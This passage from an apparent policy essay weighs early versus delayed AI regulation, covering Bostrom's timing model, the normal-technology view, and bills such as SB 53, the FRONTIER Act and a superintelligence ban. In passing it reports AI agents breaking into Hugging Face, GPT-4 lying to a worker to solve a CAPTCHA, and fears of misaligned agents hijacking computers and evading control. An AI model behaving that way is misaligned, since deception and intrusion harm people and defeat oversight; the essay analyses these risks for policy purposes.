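One argument for waiting is that legislators may regulate the wrong thing. In that case, a may be close to zero, and companies may put effort into compliance that they would otherwise have put into reducing risk. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if governments paused AI development before it was dangerous, people might conclude that the pause had been pointless and refuse another when it was needed. Early action would then lower the share of the loss that later action could prevent.

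Early restrictions can also prevent learning. Engineers made aircraft safer largely by flying them and investigating crashes, and much of what researchers know about how AI agents misbehave comes from running them. Finally, a bad institution can be as hard to remove as a bad technology. A licensing agency acquires staff, procedures and a group of licensed companies that may prefer to keep newcomers out.

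In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, it is worth giving up some benefit to avoid a decision they cannot reverse. Both sides can cite this result, since a permanent ban and the release of an uncontrollable system are both hard to reverse. But a ban is easier to reverse, because legislatures sometimes repeal laws and can write expiry dates into new ones. This difference favours early action against existential risks in particular, provided the measure is easy to correct.

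The intrusion into Hugging Face supports both sides. It was a warning that came well before any catastrophe, and researchers learned a lot from it, which suggests that b need not be near zero. But a warning raises b only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier signs, and two months after the attack Congress was heading for its election recess without having passed an AI safety law.

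Whether governments should act now or wait depends on the measure. Acting early probably has the least advantage, and may be worse than waiting, for detailed technical rules that assume today's methods will last. Its advantage is probably clearest for measures that produce evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the data on automated AI research exists only inside the companies, so a government that waits may learn very little. Collecting this data improves whatever the government does later.

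Preparation can be worthwhile even for people who want to postpone the main decision. If it raises from b to b′ the share of the loss that later action would prevent, it is worth doing when it costs less than p(b′ − b)L. With p at 0.05 and L at $3.4 quadrillion, raising b by 0.001 would be worth $170 billion. The World Internet Conference report recommends this kind of preparation for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse. It calls for developers to set capability thresholds in advance and to keep the option of returning to an earlier version or shutting a system down. It also recommends reassessing priorities regularly as evidence accumulates.

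### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for a more patient approach is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They use "normal" to mean that AI will probably transform society over decades, and that people can remain in control of it as they have with other technologies. The word does not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

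Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods advance faster than they are turned into products, and that people and organisations change how they work more slowly still. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised production, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence. They also expect supervising AI systems to become a growing part of human work. Companies would keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

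Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting a number on p. In their view, nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should not base drastic policies on such estimates. They recommend policies that produce acceptable results in many possible futures, along with research that reduces the uncertainty. Their general strategy is resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, arguing that this would be difficult to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a handful of companies whose failures would affect all of society.

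If they are right that adoption will be slow, b stays high, because institutions will have many chances to notice and correct problems. The dispute about waiting is then largely about when advanced AI will arrive and how well people can control it.

Their account is persuasive for hospitals and courts, but less so for AI research, where a company can use its own new model without getting a regulator's approval or redesigning a factory. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not prevent rapid progress inside the company, though it could still limit the resulting systems' effects on the world. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, since people would still have to run experiments, create supply chains and comply with regulations.

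The practical disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with members of the AI Futures Project. The two groups still disagreed about when very advanced AI would arrive, but they agreed that it would not be a normal technology if it came soon, that alignment was unsolved, and that governments needed the capacity to track what AI companies were doing. They also supported transparency, auditing and reporting.

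The two approaches conflict most directly when a measure would help under one future and harm under another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open competition, including releasing models that anyone can download, partly because defenders can use them too. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control if their forecast is wrong.

Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into four functions and give examples of each:

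| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Require more than a password to log in |
| Absorb | Trace contacts and quarantine the infected | Isolate infected machines while backup systems keep running |
| Recover | Distribute stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Restore data from offline copies |
| Adapt | Strengthen international biosecurity rules | Reward better security and share reports of incidents |

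Most of these measures would be useful even if AI progress stopped, because people also need protection from natural pandemics and human hackers. A legislator can therefore support them without settling the arguments about superintelligence.

Hardly anyone has tested resilience measures, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well they work against AI-related harm. They also note that research on defences can help attackers. Spending is small too. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and OpenAI committed $50 million to a group of causes that included public understanding of AI. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of several causes the pledge covers.

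Resilience is also better suited to recoverable disasters than to existential risk. The examples for failures of control rely mainly on a person being able to take over when an AI system goes wrong. This would work against a faulty system, but not against one that could stop that person. Resilience could still delay a system trying to seize power, because well-defended networks would be harder to enter.

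### The cost of delayed benefits

Early action can also lead to deaths if it delays cures that advanced AI would make possible. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare to constrain an intelligence explosion, but they accept that one could bring medical advances forward by years or decades.

Bostrom makes the most detailed case that the harm done by delay should limit how long people wait. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The patient may reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

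His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

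(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any x below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33 per cent.

A choice between now and never makes launching look better than it should, because people could also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall over time. If p₀ is the risk at the start, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

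t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, it gives the following delays.

| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

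If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting leads to more deaths without making AI much safer. A short wait is enough to get most of the benefit if the work progresses very quickly. The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety work makes steady but slow progress.

In the middle of the table, the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, so waiting for the first year lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year and lose their chance of a much longer life. These effects nearly cancel out, so the best time to launch in the model is after eight months, when the risk is still above 18 per cent.

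Bostrom's main result, that delays should usually be modest, holds under several refinements. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, as does valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait, shortens it, as does expecting a much better life after superintelligence.

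Bostrom expects safety work to go much faster once researchers have the actual system to study, so he thinks a short pause at that stage would achieve more than the same pause earlier. He supposes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, before the easier problems run out. He sums up his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being prepared to slow down before deploying it fully. He also recommends basing the launch date on the results of safety tests instead of fixing it in advance.

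The obvious objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it counts only people now alive. Giving weight to future generations would justify much longer delays. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, and he does not retract it. In an opening note to the forum version of the paper, he says he left that kind of analysis for future work. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion, apparently by Bostrom, adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

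The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the paper more strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading fits the first half of Bostrom's slogan but not the second, and Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

The conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, even for people who care only about those now alive. Replacing 1,400 years with 60 in the formula lengthens the best delay in the middle of the table from eight months to almost eleven years. Bostrom also accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, but he does not estimate how likely that is. The 1,400-year figure also depends on the treatments reaching everyone, including people in countries where many still lack basic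 medicine, so a reader who doubts that they will has reason to accept much less risk.

The advice to hurry first and pause later also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use up its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that such leads are currently only a few months. A longer pause would require governments to act, and even on Bostrom's schedule they would have to start preparing before the system exists.

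## Disclosure, testing and licensing: measures that prepare for the risk

Most AI safety rules that governments have adopted or proposed since 2023 don't limit how fast companies can improve their models. The weakest call for companies to describe what they are building. Stronger ones make companies let outsiders test their models, and the strongest would bar companies from releasing a model without government approval. Supporters of nearly all these rules have argued that time is short, and some have warned that humanity's survival is at stake.

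### Declarations and an executive order

At the British government's summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the declaration, the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or failures of control, and understanding these risks is "especially urgent". The declaration sets no thresholds or penalties and puts no duty on any company. But the summit led to the series of international scientific reports that Bengio chairs, which have given legislators better evidence.

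The agreement did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that focused much less on catastrophic risk. Britain declined to sign, partly because officials thought the statement did not adequately address national security. The United States also declined, and Vance warned the delegates that too much regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. A year later, at the next summit, in India, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against focusing on "safety and speculative risks", according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

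President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government about the training run, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The dangers it listed included models that helped non-experts make weapons, carried out powerful cyberattacks or evaded human control through deception. Republicans said the order hindered innovation, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. A president can issue an executive order much faster than Congress can pass a statute, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

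### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so states wrote their own. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly sixteen times the compute needed to pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

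Developers above both thresholds must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law doesn't limit how much risk is acceptable, so a company could comply by publishing and following a plan that allows a great deal of risk.

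New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

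Opponents of both laws complained mainly about a patchwork of state rules. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said laws like the RAISE Act threatened American competitiveness and announced a campaign against the Act's sponsor. The White House objected even to a Republican bill in Utah that mostly mirrored SB 53 but also required plans to protect children. According to Transformer, the White House was "categorically opposed" to the bill, although AI companies did not seem particularly worried about it.

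Companies can disclose information with little effort, and legislators can use it to write better rules later. But companies decide how to describe themselves. For example, METR judged that Anthropic's public report of August 2026 understated how much its research had accelerated. Requiring companies to publish information is therefore more useful if outsiders can check it.

### Testing and outside audits

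California had nearly adopted a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and comparable harms. Developers would have had to assess their models before release, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms.

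OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did many investors. Critics feared that developers who published their models' parameters would be liable for what others did with them. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, though he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected to choosing which models to cover by their size and cost, because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and regulating only the large ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

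Newsom's objection to the compute threshold is reasonable, but it applies equally to SB 53, which has the same threshold and which he signed a year later. A misplaced threshold does less harm under SB 53, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some extra paperwork, whereas SB 1047 might have required the same developer to keep the model off the market. Faced with the evidence dilemma, Newsom chose to wait when he vetoed SB 1047, and one downside was that the bill's annual audits did not begin in 2026.

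The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The examples in its preamble include weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers must test models that pose systemic risk, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

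These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for two years, arguing that the rules were unclear and would make Europe less competitive. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, saying the code went beyond the Act.

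Illinois was the first American state to add audits to the disclosure requirements. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the bill, SB 315, passed the Illinois House unanimously in spring 2026, despite opposition from a network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and from other trade groups. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, which suggests they did not expect compliance to be burdensome. By July, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's office counted it among the states' frontier safety laws.

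The Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own safety policies. If a policy calls for a test of biological risks every six months, the auditor can find that the company skipped one. The auditor does not have to ask whether six months is too long, or whether the test would reveal a dangerous model.

The White House Accord of September 2026 also relies on audits, but no law backs it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump. It consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but leaves open the possibility of later regulation. In December, the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest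 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

That deadline falls about three months after the signing, far sooner than Congress could have managed. This speed is the best argument for the Accord. Its obvious weakness is that it is voluntary, so companies can leave. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, replied that moral authority was not enough. He argued that there is too much profit in moving quickly, and that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind competitors that do not.

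Hiring an auditor also doesn't guarantee a good audit. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

### Power to block a release

Auditors can find a danger in a model but have no power to stop the company from releasing it. To address this, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that frontier models be regulated as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government could then "block or deter" the release of an unacceptably risky model, subject to safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

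The word "deter" is imprecise, since a fine can deter a release without preventing it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Amodei's next outline, on 30 November, again included government authority to block models that independent testers found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

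The bill Hashim preferred was the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. One of its backers, Representative Scott Peters, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill has three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes them as follows:

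| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
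| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

Unlike the Illinois auditors, the verification organisations would assess whether a company's precautions are good enough. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, so a suspension could last 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

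The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how large and how probable each is. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the loss it would cause, the test is roughly

B > pH

For example, if all American lives are valued at $3.4 quadrillion, a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all Americans would pass if its expected benefits were above $340 billion. A model with a 1 per cent chance of killing fifty people would need expected benefits of only $5 million. The test makes sense for ordinary technologies, whose accident rates people can measure, but researchers cannot measure the probability of extinction. Companies could also easily make a model look acceptable by using optimistic estimates of its benefits.

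Another weakness is that the official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill directs that official to take better algorithms into account, but these are usually a reason to lower a threshold, because they let developers build the same capabilities with less compute. If a dangerous model needed only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

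Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and rely on independent organisations for testing. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind" for years and that Congress could not wait.

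When tests are inconclusive, the FRONTIER Act would let a company release its model unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger, and the Secretary would have to justify an order blocking release at a hearing, whereas a licensing law would make the company wait for officials to approve the model. Inconclusive results may be common, since tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous capability. Licensing would therefore stop more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones.

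A bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would probably not have applied to that intrusion, because it began inside a test and most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had not released.

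### Pre-emption and the bills' progress

The longest argument about the FRONTIER Act has been over pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law. It began in June, when Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, criticised the three-year override, while two technology trade associations supported the draft.

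Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that safety advocates were divided over the bill. Some thought it was worth accepting a weaker bill and giving up stronger state laws to start building federal oversight immediately, rather than lose time waiting for a more favourable Congress.

The July bill would have stopped states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on to it. Advocates who held out for better terms got them in the proposal, but they may have lost their leading Republican supporter.

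Neither chamber had passed any of these bills by 4 December. The FRONTIER Act had eleven co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

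The July version of the FRONTIER Act would add to the delay after passage, because it gives large developers a year to publish their first safety frameworks. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the frameworks would be due in June 2028, around when Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be automating months-long research projects.

### Statutory catastrophes and existential risk

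Legislators who warn that AI could end humanity have written bills that address far smaller disasters. The table compares the harms covered by the main texts with an existential catastrophe.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage | From a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Not always |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | Yes |
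| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No number | No number | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Everyone, or possibly nobody if people permanently lose control of their future | No number | No |

Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, either the casualties or the damage is enough to meet the threshold. The harm must also come about in particular ways, such as a model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. This definition covers sudden extinction caused by an uncontrolled AI system, and its low threshold also covers much smaller disasters.

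There are good reasons to set the threshold for harm well below extinction. Penalties can't be enforced after everyone has died, so the law has to regulate something that happens earlier. A model that can evade its developers or help make a pathogen is dangerous well before it could kill everyone, and inspectors can test for those abilities. Investigators can also study why a safeguard failed after a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage, a thousandth of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's argument.

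A bill that sets a low threshold for harm is also easier to pass. Legislators who dismiss the risk of extinction can still vote to prevent fifty deaths, much as people with very different estimates of that risk could sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

Some existential catastrophes would still fall outside these definitions. People could gradually lose their say over the future through thousands of lawful business decisions, without any incident that killed fifty people. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal draft of June 2026 did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The bill that followed in July added that requirement, which made the bill harder to apply to harms that accumulate.

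The U.S. House of Representatives text also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a government that used AI to entrench itself by legal means. The text does not count losses in share value as damage either, which leaves out much of the market crash in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

The definition of a reportable incident is broader, since the FRONTIER Act requires a company to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it harms nobody. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, although it killed nobody and apparently did far less than $1 billion of damage. Such reports are useful against existential risk if dangerous systems tend to fail in small ways first, but they would be much less useful against a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

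### The federal case against mandatory licensing

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and that the federal government later came to oppose even state regulation of frontier AI. In early June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them.

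The administration's main argument is about competition. AP reports that Trump regards the AI industry as critical in the global race and as an engine of the American stock market, and that he has opposed anything that might hinder it. A licence could delay every new model while officials review it, and Chinese developers would not have to wait. In March, the White House asked Congress for laws on child safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI, but none on catastrophic risk. This fits Kratsios's view that such risks are speculative.

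Licensing also has drawbacks unrelated to a race with China. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to decide complicated trade-offs well, and by calling for safeguards against favouritism, he acknowledges that a government could misuse a power to block models. A president could delay a critic's model and readily approve a friend's. Voluntary testing avoids some of these problems and can begin without waiting for Congress.

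But the administration may already be doing something close to licensing. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, a licensing statute might add less delay than the administration suggests. It could also protect companies better than an informal system, because Congress could write down the criteria and give companies a right of appeal. The objection that the risk is speculative has also become weaker, since AI agents have now broken into real companies, though those intrusions are still very far from a catastrophe.

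Trump can veto any of these bills. Even with the majorities they won in November, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

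## Slowing down and prohibition: measures that buy time

An outside audit is useful even if dangerous AI turns out to be decades away, because people can use its findings later. A slowdown helps only if it delays the danger and people make use of the delay, and it immediately delays whatever benefits AI would have brought. Supporters have to show that a slowdown would gain time even if rivals tried to carry on, and that safety research or regulation would be further along by the time it ended.

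The smaller the risk of extinction, the larger the share of it that a delay must remove to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, where advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.07 percentage points. That is about 1/300 of the risk for someone who puts it at 20 per cent, and more than half for the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, who put it at 0.12 per cent.

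### Prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence. Their book calls for an international treaty, since a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. They would set a very low limit on unmonitored compute, because nobody knows how little a superintelligence might need. They suggest that anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 should have to accept international monitoring. They would also prohibit research on more efficient algorithms, because such algorithms could let a secret project succeed with fewer chips.

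The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Unlike the one-sentence statement of May 2023, it proposes a policy and sets conditions for ending it. Scientific consensus is a demanding condition, since the AI Impacts surveys show that researchers disagree widely even about the size of the danger.

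Sanders and Casar turned the demand into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 and 24 September 2026. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one. An advanced system is generally one that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust every year.

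The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions.

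The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the pause would cover many models well behind the frontier. Read literally, the rule against modification would stop a company from fixing a dangerous fault in a covered model.

The ban on precursors is more practical than the ban on superintelligence, because inspectors can test for these abilities before anyone has built a superintelligence. But read strictly, it would cover models that are years old. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had falsely told a hired worker during a test that it had poor eyesight, to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

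The length of the pause would also depend on how quickly the government staffed the new department, and a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Some campaigners who share his fears did not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". Both versions of the bill were still in committee when The Standard described them.

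### Pacing

In July 2026, frontier AI employees signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. As quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the letter called for an international effort to develop the means to slow down, but did not say when anyone should use them. This is a request for preparation, which is less than the letter's title suggests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should start slowing down immediately. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

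His plan has three steps. First, each company would embed outside evaluators and give them employee-like access to its systems and records. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

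In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams describes the pacing element as safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may be used to help develop its successors. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

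A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, and so rules out a runaway acceleration. The table gives estimates of the effect based on Chan and colleagues' projection of nine doublings in software quality, which starts from the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. The estimates assume that quality cannot double in less than the waiting period. The last row uses a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to let companies use a model for AI research only once it is about nine months old.

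| Waiting period | Fastest software progress, compared with the recent rate | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fixed limit | 17 months |
| 14 days | About 10 times | 17 months |
| 60 days | About 2.3 times | 22 months |
| 90 days | About 1.5 times | 29 months |
| 9 months | Half | 81 months |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's present rule would not delay the nine doublings. Amodei's proposed law would prevent the most extreme acceleration but still allow software to improve faster than it has recently. Only the nine-month rule would slow software progress below its recent rate. The rules' real effects would probably be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait for a new model, and one new model might bring several doublings.

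The calculation partly supports Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit. Common Dreams quotes him as calling the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the plan's case-by-case approval of models. Nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so they fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval.

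Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It does not mention any limit on how fast capabilities may grow, so the bill as described there has more in common with the FRONTIER Act than with Amodei's speed limit.

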